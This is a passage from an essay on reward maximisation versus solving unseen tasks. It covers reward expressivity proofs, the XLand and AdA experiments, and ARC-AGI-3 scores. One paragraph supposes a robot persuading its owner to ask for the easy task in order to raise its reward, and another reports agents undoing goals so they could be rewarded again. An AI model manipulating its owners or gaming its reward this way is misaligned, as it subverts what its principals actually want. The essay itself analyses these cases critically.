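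- **Novelty:** for any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- **Learnability:** if t < t′ < T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

A series is novel to an observer if there is always something harder to predict further ahead, and learnable if seeing more of the series always helps the observer predict what comes next. Random static on a television isn't novel in this sense, because the observer soon learns everything about it. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, the series isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next. Aircraft designs could be novel to both a mouse and an engineering student, but only the student could learn from them.

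By this definition, the Go program AlphaGo was open-ended for human players, though only at Go. AdA, an agent trained on a changing supply of simulated tasks, was open-ended for about a month before the novelty began to run out.

The definition excludes noise but not trivia. A machine that invented ever more elaborate rules for a card game nobody plays could meet both conditions. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features matter by choosing how to measure error, and they give priority to human observers. They also suggest that models trained on human data can predict what people find interesting. This would help, but a system that searches for whatever such a model rates as interesting will tend to find the model's mistakes, just as a planner tends to find the errors in a learned utility function.

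In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that "Three Dogmas" recommended adaptation without saying what it is. They propose that adaptation combines improvement towards known objectives with an open-ended search for novelty. In nature, the search continues because organisms escape competition by finding new niches, change their environments and then have to adapt to the changes, and only have to be good enough to survive and reproduce. Grass and grasshoppers, for example, can both succeed without either being the better solution.

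The requirement to survive lets evolution discard most novelties without ranking the rest. A household robot has no such requirement unless its designer adds one, and survival would be a poor choice because a robot can keep its battery charged for years without doing anything useful. Hamidi and Deacon themselves say that an agent whose engineer supplies its reward has only borrowed its standards. They look for an agent's own standards in the physics of systems that maintain and reproduce themselves. This approach may help explain living things, but it doesn't specify what a robot should do.

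The maze experiments don't support novelty as a final target either, because Lehman and Stanley judged novelty search by whether its robots reached the end of the maze. The experiments support novelty as a good way to find solutions to a problem someone already cares about. Quality-diversity algorithms use it this way, keeping many different kinds of solution and looking for good examples of each. *Open-endedness in synthetic biology* recommends such methods and warns that designers have to define novelty carefully and align it with the goal.

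## Whether tasks and rewards can be translated into each other

People who want an agent to solve unseen tasks and people who want it to maximise reward may be describing the same agent in different words. One way to find out is to translate each target into the other and see what changes.

### The easy translations

A task has a test of success, and the simplest way to translate it into a reward is to give the agent 1 if it passes the test when its budget runs out and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the agent's expected return then equals its probability of success. Goals in XLand, a large family of simulated games, are conditions on the state, which suits this method.

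A designer can translate a whole family of tasks in the same way by including the task in the state. For the robot that hears the name of one of three rooms, when two of the three doors are open, the state consists of the room it is in, the room it has to reach, which two doors are open and the number of actions left. Each episode begins with a random draw of the name and the open doors. The nine tasks become one decision process with one reward function, although the robot can see only part of the state. With a budget of two actions, the highest possible expected return is 7/9, the same as the highest possible success rate on the nine separate tasks. The designer sets the task weights by choosing the probabilities for the draw.

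Discounting can make an agent prefer a policy that succeeds less often. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 as soon as it reaches its goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A route that always succeeds after 10 steps is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, while a gamble that succeeds half the time after one step is worth 0.45. A designer who cares only about the success rate should therefore give the reward at the end of the budget, so that the delay is the same for every policy.

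Rewards can also be translated into tasks. A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance, after every step, that somebody stops the robot for good. The robot's task is then to be in the charging room when it is stopped. If it goes straight to the charger and stays there, it succeeds 81% of the time, which is its return of 8.1 divided by the maximum of 10. If it delays by one step, it succeeds 72.9% of the time. For a reward between 0 and 1, the robot can pass the test with a probability equal to the reward.

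When a goal has a single test of success, solving the task and maximising reward seem to differ only in notation. Translating between them becomes difficult when what we want can't be reduced to one test.

### Two rooms and two buttons

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues use "task" more broadly, to mean what a designer wants from a learning agent and must convey by choosing a reward function. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For example, the designer may want the agent either to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps or to reach a halfway point in under 20. A Markov reward depends only on the latest state and action, and they prove that each kind includes some tasks that no such reward can express.

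Their main example has only two states and two actions. Suppose a robot rides a shuttle that alternates between a left room and a right room, whatever the robot does. In each room it presses a red button or a blue one. The owner wants it to press red in one room and blue in the other, but doesn't mind which room gets which colour.

Let V(red, blue) be the return of the policy that presses red on the left and blue on the right. Since the buttons don't affect the shuttle, every policy visits the rooms at the same times. If n(left) and n(right) are the discounted numbers of visits, then:

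V(a, b) = n(left) × R(left, a) + n(right) × R(right, b)

Each room contributes one term, and neither term depends on what the robot does in the other room. Adding the returns of the two policies the owner likes uses all four possible terms once. So does adding the returns of the two she dislikes. Therefore:

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

If both policies on the left of this equation were better than both on the right, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. So no Markov reward can rank the policies as the owner wants. Suppose she tries giving 1 for red in the left room and 1 for blue in the right room, with γ = 0.9 and a start on the left:

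| | Blue in the right room | Red in the right room |
|---|---|---|
| **Red in the left room** | 10 | 5.3 |
| **Blue in the left room** | 4.7 | 0 |

One of the policies she likes comes first and the other comes last.

Abel and colleagues show that changing the shuttle or the discount factor doesn't produce a matching reward. There is also no matching reward for a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it picks. They also generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward. The share with a match fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithms can find a matching reward efficiently, or establish that there isn't one.

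An ordinary reward can also fail to produce the behaviour a designer wants, even when a better reward exists. Abel and colleagues tested a small grid with a goal worth +1 and a fire worth −1, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. With the ordinary reward, Q-learning learned behaviour slightly different from these policies, but with a reward computed from them, it quickly learned an acceptable one.

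The obstacle in the button example disappears if the state includes the last button the robot pressed. The owner can then give a reward of 1 whenever the robot presses a different button from last time. A robot that alternates gets 1 at every step after the first, which is worth 9, and a robot that always presses red gets 0. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) also resolves the example by constructing a suitable state. But memory adds states, and remembering the last 20 buttons would multiply their number by about a million.

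A more serious problem for an agent that has to adapt is that the right reward can depend on the environment. Suppose the owner wants the robot to press red in as many rooms as possible and doesn't care which. If the robot spends equal time in the left and right rooms, a reward of 1 for pressing red in either room expresses this. In a building where it spends four times as long in the left room, the same reward makes pressing red only on the left four times as good as pressing red only on the right. To make them equally good, she would have to reward red on the right four times as much as red on the left, so no single reward function of room and button suits both buildings. Abel and colleagues prove that a wish can have a matching reward in each environment separately but none that works in all of them. The owner could add the building to the state, but only for buildings she knows about.

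How much this matters depends on what counts as a translation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that the problem is trivial if a task is just one policy with a fixed action for each state, because the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment often can't find the best policy, so the designer has reason to care how the others are ranked.

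### Five axioms

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising a sum of rewards can capture anything people mean by a goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which goals it covers. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries, which are sets of possible histories with a probability for each. One policy is better than another if, from some step onwards, the goal's owner always prefers the lottery it produces. They also let the discount factor vary with the latest observation and action.

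They prove that a Markov reward can represent the owner's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent. If someone offers her an apple or a banana, she can pick one or honestly say that either will do.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, she prefers apples to chocolate.
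- **Independence:** if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to a flip of the same coin for a banana or chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if a banana comes between an apple and chocolate in her ranking, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by that experience's discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. If a good meal is worth 10 more than a bad one, and a ride in a lift has a factor of 0.9, then a ride followed by the good meal is worth 9 more than a ride followed by the bad one.

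The first four axioms guarantee a utility function u over histories, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The fifth turns this utility into a sum of rewards. For an experience t followed by history A or history B, it requires:

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The equation becomes u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Applying it twice to a history of three experiences gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is a discounted return.

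The button example breaks the fifth axiom, which allows a shared beginning to shrink a preference but not reverse it. The owner prefers blue in the right room after red in the left, but prefers red there after blue. To produce both preferences, the two beginnings would have to multiply the same difference by numbers of opposite sign, and a discount factor can't be negative.

Someone who satisfies only the first four axioms can still define a reward by setting each step's reward to the change in the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that this makes the hypothesis trivially true, but computing such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

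### Goals that break the axioms

Some people think that certain values can't be compared at all. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy, an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Being unable to compare two plans differs from being indifferent between them. If an owner is indifferent, a small improvement to one plan should make her prefer it, but if she can't compare them, she may still have no preference. Her inability to compare them violates completeness. A reward function would assign a number to each plan, which would imply a comparison she hadn't made.

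Goals that involve risk can break different axioms, and adding memory fixes only some of these violations. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. An owner would have this preference if she wanted to maximise the expected square root of the total reward, since the guaranteed reward scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But if the robot had already earned 100, the gamble would score higher, at 10.27 compared with 10.25. Adding the same earlier reward to both options reverses her preference, which breaks the fifth axiom. Including the running total in the state solves this.

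Suppose instead that she scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance. A certain 1 scores 1 and a certain 0 scores 0, so she prefers the 1. But an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. Mixing each option with an equal chance of 0 therefore reverses her preference, which violates independence. Extra memory can't fix this, because no utility function over histories fits her ranking.

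Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar goal. The robot first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With a large penalty on variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and say that a larger state overcomes it. That seems right for the best policy, since the owner can reward a robot with memory for choosing the opposite, but rewards still can't reproduce her ranking of all the other policies.

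Limits on average harm also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a courier robot may cause at most half a collision a day on average. A fast plan makes 10 deliveries with one collision, and a slow plan makes 4 with none. The fast plan exceeds the limit, so the owner prefers the slow one. But if she mixes each plan equally with the slow plan, she prefers the fast mixture, because it averages 7 deliveries to the other's 4 and its half a collision is within the limit. Calling her irrational would be harsh, since a company with a thousand robots and a limit on its total accidents might reason in a similar way.

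A task that allows no chance of a collision violates continuity. Suppose ten safe deliveries are better than four, and four are better than a collision. Continuity requires some gamble between the ten deliveries and the collision to be exactly as good as the four. No such gamble exists here, because any chance of a collision rules a plan out.

### Other languages for goals

Abel and Ho treat reward as one language for stating goals among many. They compare the languages by what they can express and by how easy they are to work with. These are some of the languages in their table, with examples added:

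| Language | Example of a goal | Compared with Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | Every cup is in the cupboard | Expresses as much |
| Constrained reward | Most deliveries, with at most half a collision on average | Expresses more |
| Lexicographic reward | Fewest collisions, then most deliveries to break ties | Expresses more |
| Satisficing | At least 20 deliveries, with no credit for extra ones | Expresses more |
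| Temporal logic | Check the workshop before charging | Expresses more, including order in time |

Several of these languages involve more than one objective. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. Suppose the owner scores three policies on tidiness and quiet, giving them (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). She judges each policy by its lower score, so she prefers the third. With any positive weights, one of the first two has the highest weighted sum. Equal weights of 1, for instance, give 10, 10 and 8, and unequal weights raise the higher of the first two sums relative to the third.

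A lexicographic goal, such as avoiding collisions first and making deliveries second, fails for a similar reason. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 and the reward for a delivery is 1, a robot will accept an extra 0.01% chance of a collision to make one more delivery, since the expected penalty is only 0.1. Raising the penalty makes such trades rarer but never rules them out.

Temporal logic is a language for statements about sequences of events, with words such as "eventually", "always" and "until". Suppose the goal is that the robot should eventually charge, but not until it has checked the workshop. The designer can track this with a memory that has four possible values: not checked yet, checked, finished, and charged too early. She adds this value to the state and gives a reward of 1 when it changes to "finished". Researchers call this a reward machine. A temporal goal therefore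 needs only a larger state if a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to determine whether the robot has succeeded. A constraint on averages or a lexicographic priority needs a different kind of objective, because adding memory cannot turn it into an expected sum of rewards.

Other goals concern what an agent could do. Skalse and Abate call these goals modal and prove that ordinary rewards typically can't express them. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. A designer who knows a building well could work out which rooms the robot couldn't get back from and penalise it for entering them. She would need a new list for the next building, even though the instruction would be the same.

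A goal language is also useful if it lets people combine goals. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can join the two goals with an "and". Abel and Ho warn that combining the best behaviours for separate goals doesn't work as well. A rat may know the best route to a large cheese that passes one small cheese, and another route that passes a different small cheese. The average of the two routes may lead straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones, so the rat has to combine the goals before it plans. Markov rewards are less convenient to combine, but they make planning easier because the agent can work out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it.

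### When everything maximises something

Reward can also express too much. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a sufficiently capable agent will appear to maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky reasons that an inconsistent agent loses things for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. After three swaps it has its original fruit back and is three pence poorer.

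Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. For any policy, we can define a function that gives a history 1 point for every step at which the agent did what that policy would do, so an agent that follows the policy gets the maximum score. This works for the fruit trader and for a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made the observation before Shah. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) says that he is broadly correct, but that the issue is more complex than he made out.

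The objection is substantive because people do care about histories, meaning how they reach a state as well as the state itself. AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has tricked a passenger out of her money. After flying out and back, she is where she started with less money, but she wanted the trip.

AI Impacts replies that an agent's coherence depends on what it actually wants and believes, not on whether an observer could invent a utility function for it. A passenger who wanted only to be at home with her savings has made a mistake, even if someone else can invent a goal that explains her behaviour. This is a good reply for agents whose wants we can identify independently, but it helps less with a neural network if we can only observe its behaviour.

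Another reply is that people usually train agents by scoring their results, so an agent that goes round in circles will do badly and training will change it. This is a good reason to expect many trained agents to pursue outcomes. But the argument depends on how people train agents and doesn't follow from the mathematics of utility.

The claim that an agent maximises some function is informative only if the function is restricted. For example, suppose a robot circles endlessly through three rooms, and its reward can depend only on which room it is in. If one room is worth more than another, staying in the best room beats circling. Circling is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are worth the same, in which case every other policy is optimal too. So a reward for rooms can't explain why the robot circles. A utility function over histories can, but it could also explain anything else the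 robot might have done.

For the same reason, Shah's construction is no use as a research target. A designer would have to know the policy before writing down the function, and by then would no longer need the function.

### Where the two targets still differ

When the designer puts the task into the state, the owner's request becomes part of the world, and the robot may be able to influence it. With a budget of two actions, the robot is certain to succeed only if the name is "store", where it starts. If it could persuade its owner to say "store" every time, its expected return would rise from 7/9 to 1. Someone who thinks the goal is the owner's to choose would call this cheating. The designer can prevent it in the mathematics by making the draw independent of the robot's actions, but a real owner is part of the robot's environment, so the robot may still be able to influence the request.

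The designer of the combined decision process also has to list the possible tasks in advance. If the owner buys a house with a balcony and asks the robot to go there, a reward function that covers only three named rooms gives the robot no reward for obeying. A reward based on the owner's approval could cover the balcony, because she decides each time what counts as success. Supporters of a single reward can therefore keep the formula fixed while the goals change, and supporters of unseen tasks can call the same arrangement a new task with a new test. Both sides still have to decide whether the designer or the user supplies that test, and whether it can change after training.

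Translating between tasks and rewards also does not settle what to measure. Whether a task is unseen depends on the agent's past, but the reward function is the same whether the robot has practised in a building a million times or never entered it. If two robots start with the same knowledge and end with the same return, the one that needed less practice scores higher on Chollet's measure. It can also score higher under an ordinary reward function if the designer counts the reward lost during practice.

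## What experiments show about training agents to adapt

Researchers at DeepMind studied how much practice, and what kind, an agent needs before it can handle a task it has never met. They used XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates both the landscape and the rules of the game. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on about 700,000 XLand games and tested it on games it had not trained on.

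### Goals built from the simulator's state

An XLand world contains ramps, coloured floors, up to three players, and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Goals consist of predicates, which are simple statements about the simulator's state that are true or false at any moment. "The purple sphere is near the opponent" is one. Others concern what a player is seeing, holding or standing on. The software joins predicates with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or" to make a goal. The reward at each step is:

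r(s) = max over options of [ min over the option's predicates of φ(s) ]

Here φ(s) is 1 if a predicate is true in state s and 0 if it is false. An option is satisfied only if all its predicates are true, and the reward is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. Take the goal "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent". A player who holds the purple sphere but is far from the yellow one gets min(1, 0) = 0 for the first option. If the player can also see the opponent, the second option gives 1, so the reward is 1. With about 200 predicates, and goals of three options with three predicates each, there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals.

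In XLand, an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a reward for every step at which its goal is satisfied, so the reward depends on the state of the world. Training uses the reward to adjust the agent's network, but the agent never observes the reward while playing. It sees only the goal, the view in front of it and some information about what it is holding, so it has to judge for itself whether it has succeeded. In one test it had to put a purple cube near a black cube and a yellow cube, while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It moved the cubes around for most of a minute, happened on an arrangement that worked, and then stopped moving them.

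### Percentiles instead of a total

Adding up rewards across tasks would give the most weight to tasks that offer the most reward. A player that starts right beside the sphere it needs can earn almost 900 by standing still, while even a perfect player may earn only 50 if the sphere is at the far end of a maze. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the agent's score on each game by the best score they could get from a mixture of trained agents.

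An agent could have a high average of these normalised scores and still fail completely on a small group of tasks. Scoring the agent only on its worst task would be uninformative if that task were impossible. So the researchers ranked the scores from worst to best and recorded the score at every percentile from 0 to 50. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at all of these percentiles and better at one or more.

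For example, a specialist might score 1 on two of five tasks and 0 on the other three, while a generalist scores 0.3 on all five. The specialist has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but its three lowest scores are all 0, so the generalist is better at every percentile up to the median. If the specialist scored 1 on four of the five tasks, neither agent would count as better, because the specialist would have the higher median but the lower minimum.

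This method makes it hard to mistake narrow skill for general ability, but someone still has to choose the tasks. Stooke and colleagues, for instance, included equal numbers of games from each band of competitiveness. They also chose to ignore scores above the median.

The final agent reached at least 82% of the reference score on nine-tenths of the test games. Its median was 112%, so it usually did better than the agents that set the reference. It also earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, although one rewarded step out of 900 was enough to count.

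### Choosing what to practise

An agent learns little from most randomly generated tasks because they are too easy or too hard. XLand's software therefore ran each proposed task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. It might reject a task if the random player averaged 5 points or more, if the agent scored above 450 on any attempt, or if the agent didn't beat the random player by at least 2 points every time. As the agent improved, different tasks passed the test.

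When Stooke and colleagues removed this filter and sampled tasks uniformly, performance fell by about 65%. Removing the system that copied the best agents and adjusted their training settings lowered it by only about 20%. The agent therefore needed tasks of the right difficulty as well as an enormous supply of them.

The researchers also changed the reward for the first two of five generations of agents. An agent that has satisfied its goal has little reason to experiment, since moving something might lose it reward, so they rewarded every change between satisfying the goal and not satisfying it. An agent would achieve its goal, undo it and achieve it again. By the end of this stage, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but its score at the 10th percentile was only 23%. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward and became much more competent.

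This reward could favour a robot that tidies a room and then messes it up again, which nobody wants. It was used to teach exploration, and the agent was judged by other standards, so the agent's success is no evidence that an agent should aim at the reward used to train it.

### A new goal in the middle of an episode

Critics of "Reward is enough" argue that an agent trained on one reward has no basis for acting when the reward changes. The XLand agent had trained on many goals, but it had never seen a goal change during an episode. Stooke and colleagues tested how it handled such a change on 500 tasks. They made each episode 50% longer than usual, gave the agent one goal for the first third, and then replaced that goal with another. Over the rest of the episode, the agent scored almost exactly as well as a copy whose memory they had wiped when the goal changed.

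The old goal evidently didn't interfere with the new one. But this was an easy version of the problem, because each goal was a single predicate and the other players stood still. The agent also received the new goal as an input, in a language it had practised with throughout training. A household robot can have much more trouble if its owner changes her mind without telling it.

The agent did worse when a world broke a pattern that had held throughout training. No training world contained a pit that a player couldn't climb out of. When the researchers put a chasm between the agent and an object it had to reach, the agent fell in and stayed there. In another world, the agent had to reach an upper floor but had no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up. But it failed on tasks that required several ramps.

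Short periods of extra training helped with some of these failures. On a selection of handmade tasks, the agent earned at least 39% of the maximum reward without practice and 77% after about 30 minutes of training. A new network trained for the same 30 minutes earned 9% and got nothing on most of the tasks.

### Trying the same task again

The XLand agent had to succeed at a new task straight away. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) wanted an agent that could fail, learn from the failure and do better on the next attempt. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, they used meta-reinforcement learning to train AdA (Adaptive Agent) in an extended version of XLand.

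AdA gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The simulator resets the environment after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory. Its network weights don't change during a test, so it can carry what it learns from one trial to the next only in that memory. AdA also receives its previous reward as an input, which the earlier agent did not, so it can detect when something has worked.

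Repeated trials are useful because the tasks contain hidden rules, called production rules. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple pyramid when the two come close together. The researchers could hide the whole rule, one of its objects, or the relation that triggers it. An agent that needs a purple pyramid may then have to find out which objects make one. If it combines the wrong pair, it may destroy something it needs and have to wait for the next trial.

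With more trials, the agent AdA improved on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. One task required combining objects, and AdA tried different pairs during the first trials. Once it found the right pair, it collected the objects more directly each time. After eight trials, it scored nearly as well as a version with extra training for such tasks.

Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 handmade tasks. Both improved with practice, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the people. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was rare in AdA's training. AdA was better on some tasks that probably demanded precise control. The people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence about speed of improvement than about final skill.

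"Human timescale" refers only to the test. Before it, AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at normal speed, in worlds with the same physics and controls. Under Chollet's measure, what it learned there would count as prior knowledge. The human players also had a lifetime of experience, but very little of it was in XLand.

### Memory and variety

Bauer and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time to see which parts mattered. A simple recurrent network, which compresses all its past inputs into a fixed-size list of numbers, couldn't adapt well to these tasks. Networks with attention, which can retrieve stored information from individual past moments, did much better. A longer memory helped further.

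An agent has to learn to use its memory. AdA, trained with at most six trials per task, stopped improving after about 13 trials, and more memory alone didn't change this. Training it with up to 24 trials per task and a longer memory let it keep adapting for more than half an hour.

The choice of practice tasks mattered again. Bauer and colleagues tried two curricula, and both clearly beat uniform sampling and needed less computation to reach the same performance. One resembled XLand's filter. The other kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA's regret seemed highest, meaning those where its performance was furthest below what it could have been. The second worked better, especially when AdA had many trials.

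To test whether more varied training tasks improve adaptation, the researchers trained networks of matching sizes on two collections of tasks. The smaller collection combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games to make 200 million tasks, and the larger combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger collection scored higher on unseen tasks, and the difference was greater for larger networks. Since the learning algorithm and the kind of reward stayed the same, this is good evidence that variety itself improved adaptation. But the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how far the benefit extends to other kinds of tasks.

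### Games without instructions

XLand's agent and AdA are both given their goals, but in the puzzle games of *ARC-AGI-3* the agent has to discover the objective. A language model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but it isn't told what these actions do. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier levels.

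The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If h is the human baseline for a level, roughly the median among people who completed it, and a is the number of actions the agent takes, then:

Level score = [ min(1.15, h/a) ]²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the designers considered too much credit for an inefficient solution. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on the first four levels and fails the fifth therefore scores 25% of 10/15, or about 17%.

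When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on games that developers couldn't see. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had built for its models.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the second kind of setup in November (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

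| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The benchmark's designers had expected an AI to need many more actions than a person, even in games it could solve. At its highest reasoning effort on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It wrote compact notes for itself about where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next.

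The score does not include the cost of thinking. The run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. The cost doesn't undermine the result about learning from few actions, but an owner choosing between a robot and a person would want to know both the score and the cost.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It points out that the games have a narrow format and deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals, and don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". Each game's designer fixed the right answer beforehand, so the result doesn't measure how well an agent chooses its own goals.

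### What the model keeps between moves

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores differed because of the software around the model. On the standard setup, it carried forward only the notes it wrote. The adapted setup also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The Decoder explained that this model lost its reasoning after every action on the official setup.

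Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% with the same setup as Sol. That is still a very large improvement. The standard setup is fairer for comparing different companies' models, but the adapted setup seems more appropriate for comparing a model with a person, since people don't lose their train of thought after every move.

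Changing the software can also help a model without changing its weights. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write a game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and plan by running it. If the game did something the program hadn't predicted, the model stopped and revised its plan. On the 25 public games, this raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% to 99.2%.

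Zeng and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games with and without parts of their system. Claude scored 72.9% with the full system, 58.8% when prose replaced the program, and 52.4% when Claude was allowed to continue after a wrong prediction. An explicit world model evidently helps an agent adapt, but mainly if the agent notices when that model is wrong.

Results on public games call for some caution, because developers can study the games and build software that suits them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that handmade software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The paper also gives an example of the contamination that affected earlier ARC benchmarks, in which Gemini 3 correctly linked numbers to colours in a puzzle although its instructions did not mention the code.

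Schema also did well outside ARC. In DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of 21 public games and lost 34 lives with Schema, compared with 11 wins and 96 lives lost with the basic setup.

The leading entries in the ARC Prize 2026 competition had to run without internet access on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. It used an open-source language model and learned about each game only through its context and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Like AdA, it adapted without training its weights on the test games. These results show that an agent with frozen weights can adapt a great deal within a game. They provide little evidence about whether it could keep adapting for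 years, once its files had grown too large to search or too old to trust.

### Breadth of training or choice of target?

The success of XLand's agent and AdA doesn't favour either reward maximisation or solving unseen tasks as a target. Both agents learned mainly by maximising reward, but they trained on huge numbers of tasks and their designers judged them on new ones, so supporters of either target can cite them. The experiments varied the memory, the curriculum and the number of tasks, but never compared an agent trained on many goals with one trained on a single reward in equally varied worlds.

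The experiments do support training agents on a broad range of tasks. AdA did better with more varied tasks even though the reward worked the same way, and both agents did better when the software picked tasks of suitable difficulty. A designer can use these findings whether she wants an agent to solve unseen tasks or to maximise reward over states of the world.

AdA didn't learn from reward alone either. For its first 4 billion steps, it also learned to match the choices of a smaller agent that had already been trained. Without this help, a large version of AdA performed much worse than a small one. The effect of reward is harder still to isolate in the language models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Pre-training mostly teaches a model to predict text, so the model's score on new games can't show how much reward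 contributed. One of Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 submissions also used weights trained by reinforcement learning, but he attributes his system's performance to a combination of many choices.

A controlled comparison would vary the number of training worlds separately from whether the goal changes. Researchers could train four groups of agents with the same network, learning algorithm and number of steps. Two groups would train in 10 worlds and two in 10,000. Within each pair, one group would always earn reward for the same thing, such as time spent at a charger, while the other would have a new goal in every episode. All four groups would observe their rewards, as AdA does.

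The test would give every agent five trials at each of many new goals in new worlds. Nobody would tell the agents the goal, so they would have to work it out from the rewards they received. Otherwise the agents trained on one reward might fail only because they had never learned the language of goals. The results might look like this invented example:

| Success at new goals | One reward in training | Many goals in training |
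|---|---|---|
| 10 worlds | 20% | 25% |
| 10,000 worlds | 60% | 65% |

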